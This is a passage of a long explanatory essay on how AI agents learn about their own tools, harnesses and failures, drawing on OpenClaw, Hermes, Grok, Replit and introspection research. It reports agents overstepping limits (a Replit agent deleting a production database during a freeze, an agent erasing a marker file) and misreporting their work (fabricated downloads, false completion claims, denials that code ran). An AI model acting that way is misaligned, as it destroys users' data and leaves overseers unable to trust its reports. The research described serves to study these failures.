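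This comparison is rough. A notice can't hold as much detail as documentation, and tokens don't all cost the same, since Claude Code's guide runs on a cheaper model. Choosing the wrong page can also use far more tokens than reading the index. Reading all of the 2.2 MB reference page in Willison's example would take about 550,000 tokens.

Answering "I don't know" with a link takes the maker almost no effort, but the user then has to find the answer. Microsoft says this takes two to five minutes of searching and reading, compared with less than 10 seconds for its agent, but doesn't explain how it measured either figure. If both are right, a lookup by the agent saves the user at least 110 seconds per question, provided the answer is correct and the user doesn't check the page anyway.

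For some questions, it's better to send the user elsewhere. General documentation doesn't contain a customer's bill or explain why their payment failed, and Gloo sends people with account and billing problems to its account site or support staff.

When a model can look up an answer, the value of doing so depends on how easily the user would notice a mistake. Someone who gets the wrong keyboard shortcut finds out as soon as they press it, so answering from memory does little harm. A faulty hook or an ignored security setting can go unnoticed for weeks, so a lookup is worth the few thousand tokens it uses.

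## What happens when an agent reads its own code or searches the web for itself?

Documentation can leave things out or describe a different version of the software. If an agent's harness (the program that runs it) is open source, the agent can partly avoid this problem by reading the code.

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that runs on a user's computer, takes requests through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and works with models from several companies. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, recalls in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw* that he built the first version in an hour by connecting WhatsApp to Claude Code. For a long time, people could install OpenClaw only by copying its source code and building it, so the files that define the harness were on every user's machine, where the agent could read them.

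Steinberger says he "made the agent very aware," meaning that it has information about where its source code and documentation are, how it runs inside its harness, which model it uses, and whether voice or reasoning mode is on. When something broke, he asked the agent which tools it saw, had it call the faulty one, and told it to read the source code and find the problem.

An agent needs no special insight into itself to diagnose its harness from the source code. OpenClaw's *FAQ* advises users who are stuck to give the source code to Claude Code or to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Either can diagnose the harness from the same files without running in it.

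### Directions to the source

According to OpenClaw's *System prompt*, the harness builds a new system prompt for every run. One line gives the operating system, model and reasoning level, and a separate section gives the locations of the documentation and source code. The source location is a path on the same machine if the user copied the project with Git, a version-control program, or a GitHub address if the user installed a ready-built package.

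OpenClaw's developers tell the model to read the documentation first. If the documentation doesn't cover something or is out of date, the model should say so and inspect the source code. They also tell it not to invent commands, and to check the program's status itself when it can instead of asking the user.

OpenClaw agents keep notes between sessions, and an old note may describe how a command worked months ago. The developers also tell the model to treat notes as information about the user or as instructions, but not as knowledge of how OpenClaw works. An earlier version of OpenClaw's *System prompt* doesn't include this rule.

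Other open-source harnesses include similar instructions. *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent* (Zechner, 2025) includes the system prompt of pi, a coding agent Zechner wrote partly because Claude Code's prompt and tools kept changing. The prompt lists four tools and gives the path to pi's documentation, which the model should read when users ask about features, configuration or setup.

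Hermes Agent, from Nous Research, has a stricter rule against false denials. In *Hermes Agent*, Teknium instructs the model, "Never answer 'Hermes can't do that' from memory." The model must not treat a feature's absence from the guide as evidence that it doesn't exist. It should check the documentation index, the program's built-in help and the source code, starting with whichever takes the least effort.

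Teknium writes that the index is never behind the product, because software regenerates it from the documentation with every build. But if a developer adds a feature without documenting it, the index won't list it.

### One question, followed through the code

Suppose an OpenClaw user asks in Telegram, "Can I change your settings from this chat?"

The agent first looks for a command that does this. A search should lead it to /config, which reads and changes OpenClaw's settings file. Finding the command shows that OpenClaw has the feature, but not that this user can use it.

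The agent then has to find what enables the command. According to OpenClaw's *Configuration*, /config works only when the commands.config setting is on, and that setting is off by default. The source code can confirm the default, but the user's choice is in the settings file, so the agent has to read both. Another setting can block changes made from a particular chat app.

The documentation is less clear about who may use the command. The copy of OpenClaw's *Slash commands* distributed with the package describes /config as owner-only, but the same entry in the online copy doesn't include that restriction. The agent could find out whether the installed version has the restriction by reading the code that checks who sent the message.

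Next, the agent checks which version is installed and which version the Gateway is running. The Gateway is the background process that connects chat apps to the agent, and it can be running an older version than the one installed.

Finally, the user tries the command by sending "/config show", which displays settings without changing them. The message must contain nothing else, because OpenClaw recognizes typed commands only when they stand alone. If the settings appear, the user can read them from this chat but may not be able to change them, since some clients need an extra administrator permission to save a change.

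An agent that stopped after finding the command would answer "yes", which is true of the product but false for any installation with the default settings. After all four steps, it could say that the command exists but is switched off here, and name the setting the owner needs to change.

### What the code can and can't settle

Source code can show whether a limit that a model mentions is real. Hermes can give several tasks to subagents at once, and users sometimes report that the number "is capped". Teknium lists three places where Hermes can impose a cap. If none of them applied, according to the guide, the model is limiting itself and "rationalising it" as a limit of the software. The code can't show why the model started fewer subagents.

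The code also doesn't show which version is running. The community site bluebirdback describes a case where, after an OpenClaw update, the command line showed the new version, 2026.3.13, but the Gateway kept starting as 2026.3.11 because the background service ran a separate copy of the program from another folder. An agent reading the new files would have accurately described 2026.3.13 while running in 2026.3.11.

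OpenClaw's *Updates and rollbacks* calls such an installation "split brain". OpenClaw records its version number in the settings file whenever it changes the file. If a newer version changed the file last, an older one can still read it but will not start or restart the background service. This failure is easier to notice than an outdated Gateway that seems to work.

An agent that reads the source on GitHub can make a similar mistake. The main copy there includes changes that the developers haven't released yet, so the agent has to find the code for the installed version. OpenClaw's developers recommend installing with Git so that an agent can "reason about the exact version you run".

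Some facts about an agent's features are stored on another company's servers. If a user turns off OpenClaw's built-in commands on Discord, commands already registered there may stay visible until someone removes them. An agent that reads only the local code and settings will then say that the commands are off, even though the user can still see them in the menu. When a company controls a gradual rollout from a server, the code on the user's machine shows that the program requests a value, but not which value it receives.

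#### Compressed code

In *What Claude Code says about Claude Code (via work on CodeExam)*, Schulman, a consultant on software lawsuits, explored a compressed version of Claude Code's source with Claude Code's help. Schulman did this using a program for examining code that Schulman was building. Anthropic doesn't intentionally publish the original source, but each copy of Claude Code that Schulman examined contains a compressed version, in which software has shortened the function names to labels such as "xf" and removed the formatting. The file Schulman explored had about 525,000 lines and was slightly older than the version of Claude Code that was reading it.

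Schulman asked who was addressing whom in a line of the code that begins "You are Claude Code". Claude Code replied that Anthropic was addressing the model, and that the line belongs to a short prompt that Claude Code uses only when a particular setting is on. A program contains text for many situations, so a model that found the line by searching could have mistaken it for the prompt of its own session.

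Claude Code was less reliable about how much it had found. It kept telling Schulman that their list of the prompts in the file was "complete", but Schulman kept finding more. The list also included some text that wasn't a prompt, such as a message to users about their subscription. A model can prove that a prompt exists by pointing to it, but it would have to account for the whole file to prove that a list is complete.

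#### Abilities that aren't in the code

Steinberger was testing his prototype when he sent it a voice message without thinking. He had built support for images but not for audio, so he was surprised to get a reply. By the agent's account, it had received a file with no extension and identified the audio format from the beginning of the file. It then converted the file, found an OpenAI API key on the machine, and sent the recording to OpenAI for transcription.

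The prototype could understand voice messages, though anyone who had read its source would have concluded that it couldn't. The source accurately recorded what Steinberger had built, but the agent could also run commands, and the model could work out which ones to use. The ability depended on the model's weights and on what was on that computer. Source code is therefore better evidence that a command exists than that a task is impossible.

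### When the agent can edit the code

OpenClaw's agent can also change the code it reads, so users who disliked something could ask it to edit its own software. Steinberger says he hardly planned this, since he was already using the agent to build its harness. People who had never written software began sending their changes to the project.

In such a harness, "I can't do that" may be true when the agent writes it and false ten minutes later, once the agent has added the feature. The official documentation won't cover the change, because it exists only in that installation. The local source is then the best description available, but the agent wrote part of it. If the agent adds a comment wrongly saying that a function checks the sender, a later session may read the comment and repeat the mistake. The Hermes guide has a related weakness. It lists its authors as "Hermes Agent + Teknium", which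 suggests that the agent helped write the text it reads about itself.

An agent's edit to its own code doesn't always take effect immediately. OpenClaw's source must be built before it runs, so an agent that edits a file and reads it back may find a feature that the running program still lacks. Teknium forbids changes to the set of tools during a Hermes conversation, except when the harness compresses the context, so an agent that adds a tool would normally have to wait for a new conversation to use it.

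OpenClaw's settings tool blocks the agent from changing two settings that control how it runs commands. This is stronger than an instruction in the system prompt, which the developers describe as advisory. But the block applies only to that tool. An agent with permission to edit the harness's source code could in principle remove the check, so the developers recommend hard limits such as sandboxing, which restricts what the agent can access.

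Users can ask OpenClaw to update itself, but its FAQ calls this "Possible, not recommended". An update can restart the Gateway and end the session. It may also require a copy of the source without local edits, which an agent doesn't have if it has edited its own code.

Some self-modification happens without a separate request for each change. *Hermes Agent*, by dsebastien, describes a companion project that reads records of past runs and proposes new versions of the agent's skills, tool descriptions, system prompts and code. It then tests these versions on records it didn't use to write them. This could make the agent work better but describe itself less accurately. For example, a shorter tool description might lead to fewer mistakes because it leaves out a rarely used option. The agent would pass more tests, but it might then tell a user that the option doesn't exist.

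### Grok's search for a surname

An agent without access to its code may search the web for information about itself. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, can search the web and the social network X. In July 2025 it praised Hitler in posts on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted the posts and restricted Grok to replying with images, according to PinkNews' *Musk’s AI firm forced to delete chatbot posts after Grok rebrands itself* (2025).

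Within days, users were asking a new model, Grok 4, for its surname. TechIssuesToday (2025) reported that the $300-a-month version, Grok 4 Heavy, answered "Hitler". xAI explained on July 15 that Grok 4 has no surname, so it searched the internet and found a "viral meme" about the earlier posts (quoted in Willison, 2025).

The posts apparently came from a different model. Willison (2025) notes in *Grok* that xAI seems to have changed Grok 3's prompt in response to the incident. If so, Grok 4 treated an older model's words, which had been repeated as a joke, as evidence about itself.

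In this way, public talk about a model can become the model's evidence about itself:

1. A model writes something strange.
2. People quote it, and journalists report it.
3. A search for the model's name returns those pages.
4. The model repeats what it finds, and people post screenshots of the new answer.
5. Later searches can find those too.

A model can draw a false conclusion about itself from accurate pages. Grok had called itself MechaHitler, but that didn't give it a surname. A search can also make a claim look better supported than it is, because a hundred articles about the same post are evidence of only one post. The surname question was especially vulnerable because there was no page with a correct surname for the search to find instead of the joke.

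### Searching for an opinion

xAI's statement also covered a fault that Willison had seen directly. On July 11, he asked Grok 4 which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and told it to answer in one word. The reasoning that Grok displayed included the statement that it had no personal opinions. It then searched the web for Musk's stance and searched Musk's posts on X. After receiving 10 web pages and 19 posts, it answered "Israel".

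Another user asked the same question, and Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead. It found no recent posts from its account on the subject, then searched news sites and answered "Palestine". Two runs aren't enough to show that the search results determined the answers, because a model can answer the same question differently by chance. But in both runs, Grok looked for its own view in what other people had written. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok ran five searches and wrote a long comparison of the arguments.

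Willison read Grok's system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and found nothing in either that directed it to look for Musk's opinions. He guessed that the model connected two facts, that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. xAI similarly explained that Grok reasoned that it had no opinion as an AI, then searched for what the company or Musk might have said so that it could align itself with the company.

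This is another limit on what an agent can learn from its harness. Grok could have read its whole prompt without finding the cause of the habit, which seems to have come from its weights. xAI also treated the habit as a problem with the model. Alongside a prompt change, it wrote that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025).

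xAI's new prompt told Grok to base its responses on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or "past Grok", according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). A separate instruction dealt with the surname. For questions about Grok's identity, behavior or preferences, it said that outside sources "cannot be trusted" and told the model to avoid searching and rely on what it already knew. xAI later added the words "even when asked".

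The instruction breaks the loop, but it leaves the model to rely on its weights, which often lack even its version number. "Behavior" is also so broad that a model might apply the rule to "Can you edit images?", in which case it would not search the web even for xAI's own documentation.

Teknium's rule for Hermes is almost the opposite. It forbids denying a feature without checking. Each rule suits the questions it was written for. A feature exists in software outside the model, so a search can find evidence of it, but searching for the model's opinion can only find what somebody wrote about it or what a model said before.

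### Searching for a feature

Even for features, an open search can fail when the right page exists. In *Claude Not Knowing Claude Code?*, Eric Cheng describes asking Claude's web app about /agents, a new command in Claude Code. Claude replied that it had no detailed information. After looking through documentation and reports on GitHub, it said that the command didn't exist and that Cheng was probably thinking of another feature. It accepted that the command was real only when Cheng gave it a link to the official page listing it.

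This is one humorous, undated post without a full transcript, so it can only illustrate how research can make an answer worse. At first Claude admitted that it lacked information, but after an incomplete search it denied that the command existed.

Cheng's post describes the /agents menu, which Anthropic has since removed, so a model that found the post today would learn that the command exists and then describe it incorrectly.

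Hermes provides a similar example. Nous Research's *Delegation patterns* says the agent runs up to 10 subagents at once by default. *How to Use Subagent Delegation in Hermes Agent*, a guide on another company's site, puts the default at three. Its sample code also chooses the tools for each subagent, but according to Nous Research, the model can't make that choice. These differences suggest that the guide describes an older version, though it could simply be wrong. A model that found only the guide would have no sign of a problem, because the guide is detailed and its code looks like it works.

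### Ranking the sources

The code of the installed version is the best source on what a program can do, followed by official documentation and then the open web.

| Source | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Code of the installed version | Which commands and settings exist, their defaults and the conditions for using them | Whether that version is running, values held on a server, and what the model will do |
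| Official documentation | What the maker intends and supports | Whether a feature works in this installation |
| Open web | What people have reported, including faults the maker hasn't documented | Whether a report is correct, current or about the same model |

The best source depends on the question. Code can contain unfinished features that the maker doesn't support, so documentation is a better source on what users can depend on. The open web can be the best place to look up a strange fault, because another user may already have traced it. For instance, the community page on OpenClaw's update problem identifies the folder that held the old copy. None of these sources can supply a model's opinion if the model doesn't have one.

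OpenClaw and Hermes both direct the model to documentation before code, which makes sense because documentation is shorter and written to be understood. Claude Code's mistakes about the "complete" list show how a model can overstate what it has found in a large program. But if the documentation and the installed code disagree, the code is better evidence of what the program does. The documentation may still describe what the developers intended, in which case the user has found a bug.

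## Can a model explain what it did or why a feature failed?

Source code and documentation describe how a program should behave, but a user whose file didn't save wants to know what went wrong this time. They usually ask the model that tried to save it.

A model may be able to answer from the tool calls, results and error messages in its context. Suppose Claude tries to write a file and the harness returns "permission denied". Claude can report the attempt and quote the error. But if the harness returns only "failed", the path could be wrong, the disk could be full or a setting could forbid the change. Claude can name one of these causes as fluently as it quotes an error, because its training data includes many explanations of failed writes, but it would be guessing even if it named the right one.

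### What the model doesn't see

A harness usually gives the model the result of a tool call but little information about how it was produced. When a web search fails, the model typically can't tell whether the search company's servers are down, another program blocked the request, or other users are having the same problem.

According to OpenAI, each compaction can also leave out why a fix failed or how a component behaves. Codex now lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes when the context fills up and search the earlier text, so the model can find a test result missing from its notes.

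A command's output may not show everything the command caused. In module shadowing, for example, a program loads a file with the same name as a library it needs and runs whatever code the file contains. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) covers 62 trials in which agents triggered such code. Only 13 of their final reports mentioned the problem. The agents had shown awareness of a risk at some point in 46 of the trials, so ignorance can't explain most of the omissions.

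Three of the 13 reports denied that the code had run, but file-system logs showed that it had run 2, 6 and 19 times. In another trial, GPT-5.6 Luna deleted the file that the code had left as a marker, so anyone who checked only for that file at the end would have missed what happened. The researchers could tell because they kept logs that were independent of the agents.

### When ChatGPT reports a fault

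ChatGPT sometimes tells users, "There seems to be an issue with tool access." According to OpenAI's *How to Ask ChatGPT About Its Features*, ChatGPT produces such statements by reasoning from the conversation so far, not by diagnosing a fault. It can't observe the status of OpenAI's systems or the network, or predict whether a tool will work before trying it.

OpenAI therefore advises users to request an action instead of asking whether ChatGPT has access to a feature. A user who wants to know whether memory works can write, "Please save this note to memory." If ChatGPT calls the memory tool, the harness returns a result that the model can report. Looking for the note in the memory settings would be a better check, because the user wouldn't have to trust the model's report.

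Some of OpenAI's other advice is riskier, such as writing "Forget all previous context" or "You now have access to memory" if ChatGPT keeps denying that it has a feature. Neither sentence turns memory on. The second may correct a false denial repeated from earlier in the chat, but if memory is off, it may lead the model to claim a feature it lacks. OpenAI also suggests starting a new chat, which removes the earlier denials without telling the model anything that might be untrue.

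A model can also wrongly blame someone else's system for a failure. In *An Epistemic Failure*, Rob Tow (2026) describes asking ChatGPT to read 187 documents in his online archive of essays and inventions and suggest questions that might interest visitors. ChatGPT repeatedly said that certain pages were inaccessible and speculated that the site was blocking crawlers, the programs that fetch pages automatically. It then shaped its advice around documents it had not opened.

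Tow controls the server and could check this explanation. The server does block some crawlers, but it blocks them on every page and lets OpenAI's through, so the rule can't explain why ChatGPT opened some pages and not others. Tow also had Claude request all 187 pages as an anonymous visitor, and every one loaded. After several challenges, ChatGPT found one of the documents it had called inaccessible by another route.

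These checks rule out the crawler explanation, but Tow couldn't find the real fault because OpenAI's retrieval system doesn't provide enough diagnostic information. A failed fetch is evidence that ChatGPT couldn't open the page, but ChatGPT went further and made a claim about Tow's server.

Another site operator, whose October report Tow cites, was more careful. OpenAI's tool could read one of the operator's pages but failed when the address had a tracking label added to the end, even though both addresses returned the same text. OpenAI's system might have treated the two addresses differently in its cache of saved pages. But the operator couldn't tell whether that was the cause or the request had failed on the way to the site, so they named no cause and asked OpenAI for a record of each attempt.

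Models make the same mistake with software on their own computers. The AI Village is a project that gives models from several companies a computer each, internet access and a group chat. There, Gemini 2.5 Pro blamed bugs in the interface for its own failure to press buttons correctly, and then gave up, according to Tekofsky, in *What Do We Tell the Humans?*

### The database that came back

In July 2025, a Replit agent gave wrong answers about what it had destroyed and whether its user, Jason Lemkin, could get it back. Replit is a service whose AI agent writes and runs software for its users. Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, had blogged about using Replit on July 12, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025).

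On July 18, Lemkin wrote on X that the agent had deleted the live production database during a freeze on changes. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin says the agent claimed that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit couldn't roll back databases. Both claims were wrong, and the rollback worked.

A complete log of the session would have shown which commands the agent ran, but it might not have shown which copies of the database Replit kept elsewhere. NDTV reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, later said the company had backups that users could restore with one click.

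Documentation might have helped, but it could also have left doubt about whether a rollback would restore the production data Lemkin had lost. The Stack quotes a description of Replit's rollback that covers code edits, database changes and "AI conversation context", but the description also refers to the user's "entire development environment". A rollback that resets the conversation could also remove the agent's record of the deletion, leaving the agent unable to explain it.

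When Lemkin questioned the agent, it also said that it had run unauthorized commands and panicked in response to empty queries, according to Fortune (2025). Panic is the sort of reason a person might give after a disaster. A log can confirm that queries came back empty and that a command followed, but not that the agent panicked.

Lemkin's questions may have encouraged that answer. In *Do not yell at the language model*, Goedecke notes that Lemkin even asked the agent to write a grovelling apology to Replit's support staff, and argues that forcing a model to admit a mistake is a bad idea. A model told to apologize will tend to write what a remorseful employee would, whether or not it describes the cause. Masad separately confirmed that the agent had deleted the data, but the only evidence that it panicked is its own statement.

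### Actions that never happened

The Replit agent was explaining something it had done, but models also report actions they never took. In April 2025, the research group Transluce published tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3. The model had no tool for running code, yet it sometimes claimed to have run code on its own laptop.

Transluce suggested several causes. Training that rewards correct answers may also reward confident guesses, including guesses about how the model reached an answer. Another possible cause is that OpenAI removed the model's hidden reasoning from earlier turns. When a user asked how o3 had arrived at a number, the context contained the number but not the reasoning behind it, so the model may have invented a method that a human programmer might have used.

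Sometimes the model produces false evidence as well as a false report. In an example from *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), an agent can't download a file because its download tool is unavailable. It makes up the contents and saves them in the user's folders as if it had downloaded them, without reporting the failure. A user who only checked that the file existed would believe the agent.

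A link at the end of an answer is also weak evidence that the model read the page. Tow cites an August 2026 investigation by RESONEO, which found that ChatGPT opened no page for 93% of its answers in the free instant mode. Most of those answers relied on search results and short extracts.

Recent safety reports from AI developers suggest improvement, but they measure a wider range of behavior than false claims about tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison combines different kinds of misbehavior, so it doesn't show how often either model falsely claims to have used a tool.

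According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's automated audit looks for some more closely related errors: invented inputs, disclaimed tool results and important omissions. Mythos Preview had the best results of any Claude model tested on nearly every honesty measure. But a ranking of models doesn't show how often such reports are false, which a user needs to know when deciding whether to believe one.

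### Reports of finished work

A model's report can also be false even if the model did everything it describes. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make OpenClaw agents fail. One researcher asked an agent called Ash to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so after some discussion it wiped its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone. Ash's owner could still see the email on the provider's website.

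Ash had reset only the connection on its own machine, but it treated the success of that step as proof that the email no longer existed. Shapira and colleagues found similar gaps in other cases, including an agent that declared "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times and kept responding. They were looking for vulnerabilities and don't estimate how often agents make such mistakes.

In the AI Village, some reports had even less basis in fact. Tekofsky describes Claude Opus 4.1 claiming to be winning at Mahjong when it had matched no pieces. Claude Sonnet 3.7 said it had programmed a controller for wheeled robots, but it had run no tests and had no robot. Tekofsky found no case of a model expressing an intention to lie in its written reasoning, so these examples don't show whether the models were lying or mistaken.

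*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how common false reports are in ordinary programming. The researchers compared 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents with the records of the work before them. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim was false or went beyond what the record supported. The rate per claim is lower because most reports contain several claims. The error rates given for the researchers' detection program imply that about one claim in five was unfaithful.

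To see what kinds of mistakes agents make, Yang and colleagues also examined 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. These examples are typical:

| What the agent reported | What it had evidence for | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The work was "Done" | 225 tests passed, and it had uploaded the changes | It had uploaded them to the wrong repository |
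| A fix was "deployed and healthy" | A health check had passed | The check was for an older version |
| A plugin should "start normally" | The plugin started in a test with a stand-in for the real software | It froze when the user tried it |
| A browser audio component caused the silence | There was no sound | The agent had not isolated the component |

Wrong explanations of causes made up only 7% of the admitted mistakes. That figure may understate how common they are, because a user has to notice a mistake before challenging it. Users can easily notice that a program still crashes, but they may not notice a wrong explanation of the crash if the fix happens to work.

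After the first challenge, correcting a false report took a median of three messages from the user and nearly six minutes of recorded work by the agent. The averages were higher, at 4.3 messages and almost 13 minutes, because a few cases took much longer.

The newest models can make the opposite mistake and report finished work as unfinished. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) had models serve simulated telecom customers and label each message with the task's current stage. The researchers determined the correct label from the state of the simulated system.

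GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 labeled only 6% to 12% of their messages correctly in the middle of a task, usually naming a stage they had already passed. GPT-6 Astra got every mid-task label right, not counting a formatting error, but only 48% of the labels after the task was complete. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash also did worse at the end than in the middle.

Some of these late errors may come from ambiguity in the word "completed". In the test, handing a customer to a human employee completes the task, but it doesn't solve the customer's problem, so a model might reasonably label the task unfinished. Wang and colleagues still advise developers not to rely only on a model's own report to decide when to stop a job. In one run, a model declared a task done when the customer's connection ran at 27.5 megabits per second, although the task required at least 200.

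### When the log is enough

An agent that still has its full log can answer many questions about its work well. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, paused agents at four points during each of 37 programming tasks and asked a copy of each agent about the work so far. The copies scored 93.6% on a question about which test scripts the agent had created and what each one did.

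A separate model that read the same full record scored 92.7%, so the agents' good answers seem to come from the record and not from special knowledge of their own work. The separate model scored 52.0% when it read only the agents' routine reports. In one case, an agent discovered that changing a password could cause a server error for some users, but its reports didn't explain when this would happen. The agent could have answered a question about the risk, but a user who read only the reports wouldn't have known to ask.

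This is good evidence that agents can describe recorded events when asked. But Xu and colleagues drew their questions from facts in the record, so the 93.6% doesn't apply to questions about a server the agent couldn't observe or a backup it didn't know existed.

Even when the answer is in the log, a model may need specific instructions to find it. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra their sampled reports with the records of the work and asked it to find any unfaithful claims. It found 60% of them. When they told it to compare each claim with the record and gave it a list of common mistakes to check for, it found 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. They left out claims that the records couldn't settle, so these figures, too, apply only to questions that a log can answer.

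A complete log is usually enough to answer questions such as "Which files did you change?" or "Did the tests pass?", as long as someone checks that the result is for the right version. A log can also show why something failed if the error message includes the cause. For the file that Claude couldn't save, "permission denied" narrows the problem to something the user can check.

A log can't identify the cause of a failure when several causes would leave the same record. In the audio example, the log showed silence and a chain of connected components, any of which might have been at fault. Neither building a replacement nor bypassing the whole chain identified the faulty component. To find it, the agent would have had to replace one component at a time and check for sound. Yang and colleagues couldn't classify 56 of the 395 disputed claims they first collected, because the records didn't establish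 the state of the work.

The log can also contain the model's own mistakes. In the AI Village, Claude Opus 4.1 asked the charity Heifer International to use a tool Opus had built, and the charity declined. Opus's notes included the rejection, but also another agent's claim that the charity had "validated" the tool. In later emails, Opus wrote that Heifer was deploying the tool worldwide. Another model, o3, often invented placeholder data when it couldn't find real data, and later treated the placeholders as real. Tekofsky suspects that the harness dropped the warning that the data was made up when it compressed o3's memory. A model that consults such notes can repeat them accurately and still give a false account of what happened.

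A log of a model's actions doesn't establish why the model chose them. The Replit agent's log could have shown an empty query followed by a deletion, but that sequence would fit panic, a misunderstood instruction or a habit from training equally well.

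## What do errors about tools imply for a model's other reports about itself?

Logs cannot confirm that the Replit agent panicked, nor can they confirm much of what models report about themselves, such as that they are unsure of an answer, misread an instruction or are uncomfortable with a request. Someone who has just caught a model denying a feature it has may wonder whether to believe any of these reports.

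A model learns about its harness from text that anyone else could read. Being wrong about its own features therefore doesn't show that its reports about its inner states can't be trusted, nor does describing those features correctly show that it knows itself well.

### Why neither inference works

When Anthropic changed what Claude Code's /fork command does, a model that had described the command correctly became wrong about it, although its weights had not changed. Accuracy about features therefore doesn't measure self-knowledge, because it can fall when Anthropic edits a program that runs outside the model. Similarly, a person who doesn't know that an update added a button to their phone can still tell whether they are hungry.

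The second inference fails because a different model could give the same correct answer. If Claude reads the guide to hooks and explains it accurately, GPT-6 Astra could read the same page and explain it just as well. The same is true of a secret system prompt, because a second model with a copy of the prompt could list the tools in it just as accurately.

Privileged access is a way of knowing about oneself that an outside observer with the same text doesn't have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you feel directly but other people have to infer from your face, your words or a medical measurement. A model has no such access to facts about its harness, so neither its errors nor its correct answers about them can show whether it has privileged access to its inner states.

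### Comparing a model with an observer

Researchers can test for privileged access by asking an outsider the same question. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked subjects to explain their own behavior and had observers guess the explanations. The observers did as well as the subjects, which suggests that the subjects were also guessing.

By the same measure, when Xu and colleagues questioned coding agents about their own work, the agents did almost no better than a separate model given the same log.

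The method also works for a setting inside the system, such as temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan reported in 2025 that a model could correctly identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. But high temperatures tend to produce odd sentences, so the model could have worked out the setting by reading what it had written.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, found that models probably infer their temperature from the text they produce rather than through special access to their own settings. Asking a model for factual or crazy text shifted its estimate of its temperature, and models were no better at estimating their own temperature than that of other models.

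Song and colleagues propose that a model introspects only if its way of learning about an internal state is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computing or less. The limit on computing matters because an outsider with enough computing power and a copy of the weights could run the model and observe everything it does.

The philosopher Zakharova also argues, in *Missing the Subject*, that models can be mistaken about which system their self-reports describe, because the reports rest on public text that could equally support a claim about another system. A person who feels a pain, by contrast, can't be mistaken about whose pain it is. Kimi K2.5 confused itself with another system when it introduced itself as Claude, as did Grok 4 when it took its surname from posts by an earlier Grok.

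Some evidence favors models' self-reports. Felix Binder and colleagues found that a model trained to predict its own behavior did so better than a second model trained to predict the first one's behavior from examples. This shows that a model can have an advantage over an observer, but only after special training. The first model may also have made its predictions by producing the answer internally and then reporting it, which doesn't require it to examine how it reached the answer.

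### Injecting a concept

The best-known evidence for introspection comes from experiments in which researchers change a model's internal state and ask the model whether it detects a change. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic devised the method in 2025, and Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) compares it to neurosurgery.

As a model processes text, each layer computes long lists of numbers called activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) first found a pattern of activations for each of 50 randomly chosen words. Lindsey recorded the activations after the prompt "Tell me about [word]" and subtracted the average for other words, which left a pattern specific to the word's meaning.

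Next, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts into its network and would do so on some trials, and asked whether it noticed one. On those trials, Lindsey added the pattern for one word to the model's activations while it answered. The prompt was the same with or without an injection, so an observer couldn't tell from the prompt whether there had been one.

A trial counted as a success only if the model coherently reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then identified the concept. Without the requirement on order, the model could have started writing about the ocean and then inferred from its own text that this concept had been injected.

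Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. An injection might have made the model more likely to answer "yes" to anything, so Lindsey also injected concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally says no. The injections didn't increase the number of yes answers.

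Models' errors about their tools resemble their false denials about their features. After an injection of "ocean", one model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The model denied the injection even though it had affected the answer. Stronger injections could make the model lose track of the question or produce garbled text.

Success also depended on telling the model what to look for. In another test, Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, which is much closer to what an ordinary user might ask. Injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept.

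In another experiment, Lindsey tested whether a model can tell that it didn't intend something it wrote. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense, then asked the model about it. The model called it an accident. But when Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that point, the model accepted the word as its own choice. This suggests that its answer depended on its earlier activations as well as the visible text. It also shows that someone who can edit the activations can make a model claim an intention it never had.

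### What counts as introspection

Lindsey's definition of introspective awareness has four conditions. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would lead to a different report. The state must affect the report through the model's internal processing, not through text the model has already written. Finally, the model must represent the fact that it is in that state, rather than just being disposed to say a certain word.

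A correct statement about a harness can meet the first condition but fail the second. Lindsey gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself "a transformer-based language model" because its makers trained it to, without examining its own structure.

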